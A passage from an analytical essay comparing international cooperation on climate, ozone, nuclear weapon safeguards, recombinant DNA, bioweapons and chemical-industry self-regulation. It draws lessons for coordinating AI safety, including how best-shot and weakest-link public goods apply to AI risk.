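Hopes for the Partnership were much larger than its budget. In *Perspectives on international climate policy*, a paper from the Australian government's economic research bureau, Ford, Matysek and colleagues (2006) projected what technology cooperation might do by 2050. In their most favourable scenario, efficient technology spreads around the world and the six founding countries fit carbon capture to every new coal and gas power plant from 2015 or 2020, depending on the country. Global emissions in 2050 are then about 23 per cent lower than otherwise, though still about twice their 2001 level. Keeping Kyoto's targets unchanged until 2050 lowers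 emissions by only 4 per cent, mainly because developing countries have no targets and would by then produce about 70 per cent of the total.

The projection, which seems to favour technology over limits by almost six to one, assumes that countries would adopt the technology. Ford and colleagues did not model why they would. MacGill, Outhred and Passey (2006) point out in *International climate policy and the Asia Pacific Partnership* that power companies would probably need the equivalent of at least $25 to $30 a tonne before they captured carbon on a large scale. The Partnership offered them neither a carbon price nor a subsidy of that size. The projection therefore left out the problem described by the adoption-cost model, in which countries develop a technology and then wait for each other to use it.

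Nobody seems to have measured how much the Partnership reduced emissions. Another US fact sheet, *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2007), forecast that energy labels on televisions in China would save 17.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, well under 1 per cent of China's emissions. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Bureau of Oceans and International Environmental and Scientific Affairs* (2012) examined the office that ran the department's climate programmes, including its work for the Partnership. The office received about $214 million for these programmes between 2006 and 2010. It reported results such as the number of people trained, but in four of the 19 programmes they sampled, the auditors found figures that the records did not support. For 2010, the office did not have to report how many tonnes of emissions its programmes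 had prevented.

The United States ended the Partnership in April 2011. Many projects were unfinished, and others moved to the Clean Energy Ministerial, a forum started under President Obama that works more on government policy. Yu accepts that the change of president mattered, but thinks governments would not have dropped the Partnership so easily if they had gained more from it. Companies were keener, and 88 per cent of respondents to a 2011 survey were willing to continue the successful projects without the Partnership. Yu credits it with making this sort of cooperation between governments and industry more common.

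The Partnership funded too little research to show what a well-funded program would achieve. With no obligation to do more, its seven member governments mostly shared information they lost little by sharing.

### Mission Innovation

Mission Innovation was a later attempt to fix the shortage of money. Twenty countries, including the United States, China and India, launched it at the Paris climate conference in November 2015. Each promised to try to double its government's spending on clean energy research within five years, which would have raised their combined spending from about $15 billion a year to about $30 billion.

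The initiative's members had promised to double their spending, but it rose by roughly a third. That figure is approximate because each country chose its own baseline and decided what counted as clean energy. Members faced no penalty for falling short. When they renewed the initiative in 2021, they organized it around joint projects and did not repeat the spending promise.

An extra $5 billion or so a year is still far more than the Asia-Pacific Partnership ever had. Some of it would probably have come anyway, since governments also fund energy research to help their own industries. In the United States, Congress kept increasing the energy research budget while President Trump proposed cutting it, so domestic support seems to have mattered more there than the international pledge.

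### Kyoto's penalty

Governments had also tried voluntary targets for emissions. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each adopted the target, and Barrett reports that none of them met it. By 2004, global emissions had risen by 32 per cent.

The Kyoto Protocol replaced such pledges with legally binding limits. It required industrial countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. For every tonne a country emitted over its limit, it would have to cut an additional 1.3 tonnes in the next period.

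A government could hold out for a next limit generous enough to absorb the 130 tonnes, accept the limit and break it again, or leave the treaty. If it broke the limit again, the same rule would raise the outstanding 130 tonnes to 169 in the third period, and the country could carry that forward too. The penalty was also not legally binding, because Kyoto's rules required an amendment to make it so, and the members never adopted one.

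Other members could impose one punishment themselves, by suspending a country's right to trade emission permits. Barrett doubts that they would have used it against an important trader. Suspending a large seller would have raised the price of permits and hurt buyers, while suspending a large buyer would have lowered the price and hurt sellers. Either way, some countries that had kept their promises would have had a reason to object.

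Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada agreed to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 25 per cent above it, even without counting changes in forests and land use. The government that ratified the protocol had not adopted the policies needed to comply, and predicted that emissions would be 45 per cent over the target by 2010. The next government gave up on the target. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would withdraw, and its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would have cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the first commitment period ended, and Canada paid no penalty.

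Most of the countries that stayed did better. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that fully took part met their limits, and only nine had to buy permits or credits from abroad. That is a good record for a treaty with such a weak penalty and suggests that many governments will keep a legal commitment without much threat of punishment.

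Many of Kyoto's members could meet their limits easily. Russia's limit allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990, but its economy had shrunk after communism, and by 2005 its emissions were 29 per cent lower. Ukraine had the same limit, and its emissions had fallen by 55 per cent. The global financial crisis of 2008 then reduced emissions elsewhere. The United States never joined, and Canada, the member with the clearest case for a penalty, withdrew before anyone could apply one. Kyoto achieved compliance by sacrificing broad participation and deep cuts, the other two of Barrett's three conditions for an effective treaty.

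Kyoto probably still reduced emissions somewhat inside the countries with limits. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated that these emissions fell by about 7 per cent. They found no fall in the emissions caused by what those countries consumed, because the countries imported more goods whose production released carbon elsewhere. Such leakage can make a limit on some countries look more effective than it is.

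Kyoto also let rich countries meet part of their obligations by paying for cuts in poorer ones. Most of the early cuts involved HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. Companies could earn almost twice as much from destroying the gas as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more of both. Barrett cites an estimate that paying for the gas's destruction directly would have cost less than €100 million, saving €4.6 billion for other work.

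### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best case for combining research with enforcement. It covers chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, and related chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and to clean electronic circuit boards.

The 1987 treaty at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had more time but also had to eliminate them. The treaty limits each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't comply by closing its own factories and importing the chemicals instead.

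Members also agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would lose access to its main foreign suppliers and customers, and the loss would grow as more countries joined. The threat was believable because members stood to gain from carrying it out. Without the ban, production could have moved to non-members. The drafters dropped a plan to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, after experts concluded that customs officers could not identify such goods. The extension turned out to be unnecessary. According to Barrett, the threat of trade restrictions was enough, and members did not have to impose them.

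The trade ban alone might not have brought in the largest developing countries. China and India joined only after the members created a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' costs of complying, and both did so within two years. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007, more than ten times what the Asia-Pacific Partnership's governments committed. The payments and the trade ban affected the same governments at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

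In 1995, Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. They restricted where it could export its CFCs, while foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs around 2000, several years late.

The treaty gave research a formal role. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists reported to the treaty's members at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on the uses in which companies could replace the chemicals. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Parson (2003) gives the technical panels much of the credit for the treaty's rapid tightening. Many panelists worked in the affected industries and knew which substitutes were practical. They had a reason to be frank, since their employers needed the answers too.

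Companies also pooled research, mostly after the treaty set a deadline. In January 1988, four months after governments signed it, the leading CFC makers began jointly testing the toxicity of possible substitutes. In 1989, AT&T, the Canadian company Northern Telecom and other large manufacturers that bought CFCs formed a group to find other ways of cleaning circuit boards, and gave the results to anyone who wanted them, including competitors. They could share freely because none of them made money from the cleaning method itself. Northern Telecom reported that it spent about $1 million on switching and saved about $4 million.

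If switching saved so much money, the company could have done it years earlier, but it had no pressing reason to look for an alternative until it faced losing its supply of the old solvent. Some safety methods in other industries may be equally cheap and remain unused because nobody has had to search for them.

Shared monitoring later helped to catch a violation. In 2018 scientists reported that levels of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were falling more slowly than expected, which implied that someone was making it again. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. The Chinese government then stepped up inspections, and by 2019 the emissions had largely stopped, without anyone imposing trade restrictions on China. Researchers found the violation only because they had been measuring the air for decades, and the discovery had consequences because the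 factories were breaking an existing rule.

The Montreal Protocol's members have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. CFCs are also greenhouse gases. A study that Barrett cites found that by 2007 the Montreal Protocol had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

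### When the makers of CFCs stopped looking

The history of CFC substitutes before the treaty may be better evidence about research and limits than the treaty itself. Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, and other manufacturers began to look for replacements. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and in 1980 its environmental regulator proposed limiting the other uses.

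The search produced several promising compounds, including one that later became the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners. But they would have cost several times as much as CFCs and needed years of development and testing. Around 1980 the companies cut back the work. The proposed regulation was losing support, and it stalled after President Reagan took office in 1981. Few customers would pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal.

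In 1986, with treaty negotiations under way, DuPont said it could probably supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It increased its research spending sharply over the next few years.

The chemicals and the companies stayed the same throughout, but the companies' expectations of a limit changed. This makes the episode stronger evidence than a comparison between Montreal and Kyoto, which dealt with different problems. The science also changed in 1985, when British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But the hole did not make the substitutes cheaper or more attractive to a refrigerator maker. It probably affected the companies' plans mainly by making regulation more likely.

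Research pooling would not have solved DuPont's problem, because the company already knew which compounds might work but lacked customers for them. The prospect of a treaty was enough to make it resume work on them before any treaty was in force. Governments may therefore get some of the benefit of a limit while they are still negotiating it, provided companies believe they will reach an agreement.

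### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power provides the best evidence that the world can do without limits. When Barrett surveyed clean energy in 2009, solar panels made economic sense only in sunny places without an electricity grid. Between 2010 and 2023, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to about $115 in 2024, according to surveys by the research company BloombergNEF. Most of the world had no carbon price high enough to explain these declines, and no treaty required anyone to give up fossil fuels.

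Research caused a large part of the fall in the cost of solar panels. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) separated the factors that affect cost, such as the price of silicon, the size of the factory and the share of sunlight a panel converts to electricity, and estimated how much each contributed to the fall between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research was the most important cause overall. After 2001, larger factories became almost as important.

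The same study also examined what led to the research and the factories, and attributed about 60 per cent of the cost reduction to policies that expanded the market. Germany, for example, required grid operators to buy solar power at a high fixed price for twenty years and charged the cost to electricity users. Companies could then count on sales, so they built bigger factories and paid for more research. The 60 per cent therefore overlaps with the contribution from research.

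Batteries depended more on research. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) attributes more than half of the fall in cost between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to public and private research, especially on materials. Larger factories accounted for much of the rest. People wanted batteries for phones and laptops long before they bought electric cars, an advantage that most safety technologies lack. Subsidies and rules on vehicle emissions later increased demand.

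Research pooling between rivals contributed little to either success. Governments funded their own scientists, companies competed, and knowledge spread largely through trade. Chinese manufacturers, for instance, bought much of their early equipment from Europe and the United States. Solar power shows that large subsidies and purchase requirements can replace a limit on the dangerous product. They are easier to introduce because each country can act alone and may gain an industry by doing so. But they still involve government compulsion, since the German grid operators had to buy the power.

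Cheap clean energy also hasn't yet reduced global emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, up 1.1 per cent from 2024, according to the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists. They were more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Emissions would have been higher without solar and wind power, and they have grown more slowly in the past decade than in the one before. But solar panels produced only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and much of the new clean power has met rising demand without closing existing coal plants. Unlike the ozone treaty, which made companies stop selling the old product, cheaper solar panels only give buyers a reason to choose the new one. That reason is weakest for someone who already owns a working coal plant.

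### How far the cases can be compared

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols differed in enforcement, but they differed most in the cost of compliance. CFCs made up about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, while fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites a US government estimate that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part.

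Restraint therefore cost the United States less than its own share of the benefit, so it agreed without needing the threat of a penalty. The trade ban and the fund mattered for persuading governments with less to gain and for stopping production from moving abroad. The treaty is good evidence that penalties can complete an agreement that the leading countries already want. It is much weaker evidence that penalties could force those countries into an agreement they expect to lose from. Barrett also notes that ozone loss harms every country, while gradual warming benefits some.

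Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) allow a fairer comparison because both treaties have covered them. These gases replaced many CFCs. They don't harm ozone but do warm the climate, so Kyoto covered them together with carbon dioxide. In 2008 Barrett thought that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal could have controlled such industrial gases better. Governments took a similar approach in 2016, when they added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. It covers developing countries, which Kyoto's limits did not, and will restrict trade with countries that stay out. The United States, which never ratified Kyoto, ratified the amendment in 2022 with support from American companies that made replacements for HFCs. The amendment has attracted members, but most of the required cuts are still to come, so its ability to hold countries to their promises is largely unproven.

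The table leaves out these differences in cost, and its last column describes what followed each arrangement, which the arrangement may not have caused.

| Case | Pooled research | Limit | Enforcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Partnership | Yes, mainly information | None | None | Closed after five years, with no measured effect on emissions |
| Mission Innovation | Some, but mainly separate national spending | None | None | Research spending rose by about a third instead of doubling |
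| Kyoto Protocol | Little | Industrial countries only | A penalty countries could avoid | Remaining members complied, but Canada left and global emissions rose |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | All members | Trade ban, with payments to poorer countries | About 99 per cent of the chemicals phased out |
| Solar panels and batteries | Little between rivals | No global limit | National subsidies and purchase requirements | Costs fell by about 90 per cent, but emissions reached a record |

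## What happened with nuclear weapons, biology and chemicals

Countries in the Montreal Protocol had little to fear from each other's refrigerator research. Cooperation is harder for military rivals, because a government that helps an enemy prevent accidents may also make the enemy's weapons more useful, and it can't easily check how the enemy uses the help.

### Locks for a rival's bombs

Around 1960, members of Congress who visited NATO bases found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with only one American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off without permission. American weapons laboratories were already working on the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. Political leaders control who receives the code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe.

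An unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had a reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), compares four occasions when the United States could have helped another nuclear power with such safeguards.

| Recipient | Period | Method | Did the US share it? | Limit on the size of the recipient's arsenal |
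|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Yes | None |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | No | None |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | No | None |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Yes | START I, with inspections |

Ding attributes the pattern to how hard each method is to pass on. The idea of a code lock was simple enough to describe in a speech. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about American safeguards in December 1962, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. Soviet engineers could then design their own lock without showing it to anyone.

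Later safeguards are deep inside the warhead. Some prevent it from detonating until they detect the acceleration of a missile in flight, and others disable it if someone tampers with it. Installing them takes detailed knowledge of the warhead, much of it tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and struggle to write it down. An engineer who has never built such a device may therefore need to work beside one who has.

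Helping another country lock its warheads exposes secrets on both sides. The recipient has to reveal how its warhead works, which might teach the helper how to disable it. Pakistani officials reportedly suspected that American devices would contain a hidden "kill switch", while American officials feared giving away too much about their own designs. After September 2001 the United States gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, but not warhead locks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids helping a country to make nuclear weapons if, like Pakistan, it isn't a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Government lawyers worried that making a warhead safer might count as such help.

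American and Russian weapons scientists got past these fears by starting with less sensitive problems. They began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992 and ran joint experiments. After their governments signed an agreement in 1994, they moved on to the safety and security of warheads. Ding largely credits the trust between the scientists. Money probably also mattered, because the United States paid for much of the work when Russia could barely pay its guards. American and Chinese scientists began exchanges on storing and monitoring nuclear material in the mid-1990s. These ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

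Four cases are not enough to fully separate the effects of a method's complexity from those of the politics of the time. The Soviet case helps because the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the same years that the two nearly went to war over Cuba. Hostility doesn't seem to prevent rivals from sharing a method they can describe on paper. This fits Bucknall and colleagues' view that written protocols are among the safest things for AI rivals to share.

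### Whether the help reduced the danger

Ding set out to explain why governments share safety methods. Whether the sharing made anyone safer is harder to observe. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident in any of the four countries, including the two that the United States refused to help, but such accidents are so rare that their absence is weak evidence either way. If the chance of an accident were 1 per cent a year, the chance of having none in 14 years would be 87 per cent. Help that halved the annual risk would raise that to only 93 per cent.

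Even governments with full access to the technology for locking nuclear weapons have adopted it unevenly. Britain has exchanged nuclear designs with the United States since 1958, but according to a 2007 BBC report, the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs until 1998 with a key like one for a bicycle lock, and no code. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote that commanders had set the codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 because they feared that a real code would delay a launch. The US Air Force denies this. The Soviet Union did later put locks on its weapons, but it might have done so even without the American hint, because its leaders already wanted tight control over their officers.

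The evidence of a benefit is stronger for Russia after 1994, where American money paid for fences, alarms and inventory records at sites that had lacked them. These measures make theft harder, whatever their effect on the risk of war.

Some people worry that such help encourages militaries to take more risks, a form of risk compensation. Pakistan is thought to have kept its warheads apart from its missiles in the years after its 1998 tests, which made an unauthorized launch very difficult. A general who trusts the locks may be more willing to keep weapons assembled or send them to the field. The American experience is consistent with this worry. Locks eased objections to placing weapons with allied forces, and the number of American warheads in Europe kept rising, to about 7,300 in 1971. But the Cold War would explain that increase even without locks. Withholding help didn't guarantee caution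 either, since Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile for battlefield use in 2011.

Limits on arsenals, or the lack of them, probably affected the danger more than the locks did. No treaty capped either superpower's arsenal in 1963, and the test ban of that year only restricted where they could test. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Soviet arsenal grew from about 2,500 warheads in 1961 to about 40,000 in 1986. The world could easily be in more danger from 40,000 warheads with locks than from 2,500 without them. By contrast, when the United States helped Russia guard its weapons, START I was reducing each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and inspectors were checking. Russia therefore had fewer weapons to guard as it learned to guard them better, and nobody can say how much of any gain in safety came from the reductions and how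 much from the better guarding.

The limits also lasted longer than the cooperation. Russia ended most of the joint security work in late 2014, after it annexed Crimea, but American inspectors kept visiting Russian missile bases under a later treaty, New START, until the pandemic in 2020. That treaty has since expired.

### Biologists pause, then accept a condition on their grants

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen worked out how to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is known as recombinant DNA. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* recounts that some scientists feared a common gut bacterium carrying the wrong gene might spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. Most scientists accepted this voluntary pause. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over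 the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes it as the first time researchers in any field had agreed to stop a new line of experiments.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their principles into guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and prohibited a few experiments altogether.

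The NIH also paid for most of this research, and a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. The guidelines were therefore an enforceable limit for anyone who relied on that money, although Congress had passed no law. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding.

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Local government closed part of this gap. On the day the NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated meeting about banning the research completely, including at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). The council eventually made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Members of Congress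 drafted similar national bills, but Congress never passed one. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as experience built up and the feared dangers did not appear.

Biologists therefore moved from a promise to a limit in about two years, and the limit was easy to loosen once it looked too strict. It helped that the pause lasted only seven months, that few laboratories could do the experiments, and that the researchers themselves would have been the first to catch any disease they created. Nobody fell far behind by waiting, because everyone else was waiting too. By the spring of 1976, Boyer had co-founded Genentech to sell products made with the technique, so a pause that began then would have required its participants to give up more.

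Asilomar isn't evidence that voluntary restraint prevents disasters, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared. Some participants also faced a backlash for raising the alarm. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed Berg's warning about the safety of his own work. Researchers who expect that reaction may keep their doubts to themselves.

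### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The organizers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. A treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, was supposed to deal with those. Governments signed it in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after the meeting. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification.

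The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start, and at about the same time created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. According to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, Biopreparat came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of them used the new genetic techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

The treaty had no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American accusations led nowhere. Researchers were able to map where the victims had been on the day of the leak only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed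 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. President Yeltsin had by then admitted that the military was responsible.

The convention was legally binding, but the Soviet government broke it for almost two decades without penalty. The lack of inspection may also have given the Soviet government an excuse. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Inspectors in American laboratories could have provided some evidence against that belief.

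It is unclear whether inspectors would have caught the Soviet programme, because a factory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment to grow anthrax. But UN inspectors in Iraq uncovered a biological weapons programme in 1995, after they noticed that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria and could not account for much of it. The inspectors had unusual powers because Iraq had just lost a war, and no country would give them the same access voluntarily.

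The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has routine inspections. By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but the treaty's investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. Inspections have worked very well for declared weapons but less well for hidden ones.

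### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded later in the decade with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, and met regularly to exchange advice. Each company set its own targets and reported on its own progress. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

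King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It covered 3,606 American plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

American plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total they would expect for a plant of its size in its line of business.

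Members were dirtier than comparable companies at the start, and they improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. None of King and Lenox's tests showed members improving faster than other companies. The industry's total pollution fell by nearly half, so members became cleaner, but after 1990 other companies began improving faster while members continued at their old pace.

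One possible flaw is that members reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at first. Another is that dirtier companies had more to gain from the programme's good name. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They still estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent between 1988 and 2001, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year.

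In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists found that membership did reduce accidents over the same years, preventing about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Another statistical method also gave a reduction, but one less than a quarter as large, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

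A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore had a reason to use shared advice on preventing explosions, but less reason to follow advice on cutting pollution when they could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing so.

### What outside certification changed

Critics had long complained that nobody checked whether members complied. In 1998 a campaign group asked member plants for information that the programme required them to make public, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association had introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but these were not audits. In 2002 it voted to require every member, from 2005, to obtain a certificate from an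 outside auditor and renew it every three years.

Third-party certification, the obvious remedy, seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

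The auditors certified how a company managed safety and pollution, not how much it released. A company with excellent procedures for setting targets could set easy ones and still pass. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggested in their earlier paper that the rest of the industry may already have caught up, leaving less for certification to improve. The association itself, the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 per cent since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 plants are under outside audit. Without figures for other companies, no one can tell whether the programme caused the fall.

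King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant operators founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects its members' plants and shares what it learns with them. The scholar Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and usually on impartial checks.

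### When voluntary cooperation held

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Would an accident hurt them? | Competitive loss | Funder or regulator behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic nuclear locks, 1961–63 | Two governments | Yes | Small | None | Shared, with unknown effect on risk |
| US and Russian laboratories, 1994–2007 | Two governments | Yes | Moderate | American funding | Shared, and ended mostly in 2014 |
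| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | A small field | Yes | Small, while everyone waited | NIH | Held until replaced by guidelines |
| Nuclear plant operators | A few dozen companies | Yes | Small | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, accidents | 130 to 160 companies | Yes | Small | Regulators, but no direct link | Fewer accidents in the early years |
| Responsible Care, pollution | 130 to 160 companies | Much less | Larger | Regulators, but no direct link | No faster improvement than outsiders |

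The two halves of Responsible Care make the most useful comparison because they involved the same companies and trade association, and neither had penalties. They differed in who suffered when a company did nothing. This suggests that voluntary cooperation can work without penalties when a company bears much of the harm from its own carelessness, but needs outside pressure when other people bear it.

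Having few parties helped in several cases, but it was not enough, as China and the United States showed in 1999. Two nuclear powers also cooperated without a funder or regulator in 1962, but they only had to pass on an idea. When cooperation meant giving something up, someone could usually withhold money or close a plant. American nuclear operators were unusually well placed to cooperate because most of them had local monopolies, so a company that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose its customers to a faster one. An accident anywhere could also have turned the public against all of them, which gave each company good reason to share what it had learned.

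## How AI risk spreads, compared with accumulating pollution

An accident at one nuclear plant can threaten the whole industry, but no single coal plant makes much difference to the climate. Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, so the harm depends on how much has built up in the air. According to the UN climate panel's *Summary for Policymakers* (IPCC, 2021), warming rises almost linearly with cumulative emissions. The panel's best estimate, quoted in Eighty20's *Carbon Overload*, is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

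Emitting ten billion tonnes therefore adds about 0.0045 °C, whichever country emits it. If a country with 2 per cent of the world's emissions refuses to cut them, the others can still prevent 98 per cent of the warming that all countries could have prevented together. The harm from delay is also limited. Fossil fuels released 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, which added about 0.017 °C, so starting a treaty to end those emissions a year late would add roughly that much warming.

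Damage is less predictable than warming. The IPCC warns that scientists cannot rule out the collapse of an ice sheet or an abrupt change in ocean circulation. A small addition of carbon could do far more harm near such a tipping point than the same amount did earlier.

A catastrophe from AI doesn't have to build up gradually. One developer losing control of a powerful model, or one person using a model to help start a pandemic, might be enough, however careful everyone else is. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and more people can use a capability as it becomes cheaper or once someone publishes it.

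### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists have traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as cuts in carbon emissions do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. If each family on an island maintains the sea wall along its own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, the world needs just one of them to succeed.

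Safety knowledge resembles a best shot, because a laboratory that finds a reliable way to control advanced AI can tell all the others. Using that knowledge is closer to a weakest link, because a method protects nobody from a developer that ignores it. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same categories to AI. Their examples of a best shot include advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended). They compare unsafe development in one country to a disease that emerges in one place and crosses borders.

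Hirshleifer found that free riding tends to be a smaller problem for weakest-link goods than for goods that depend on total contributions, and a larger problem for best-shot goods. A family has reason to maintain its part of a flood wall because neglecting it would flood the family's own house, whereas a laboratory can leave a vaccine for someone else to develop. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

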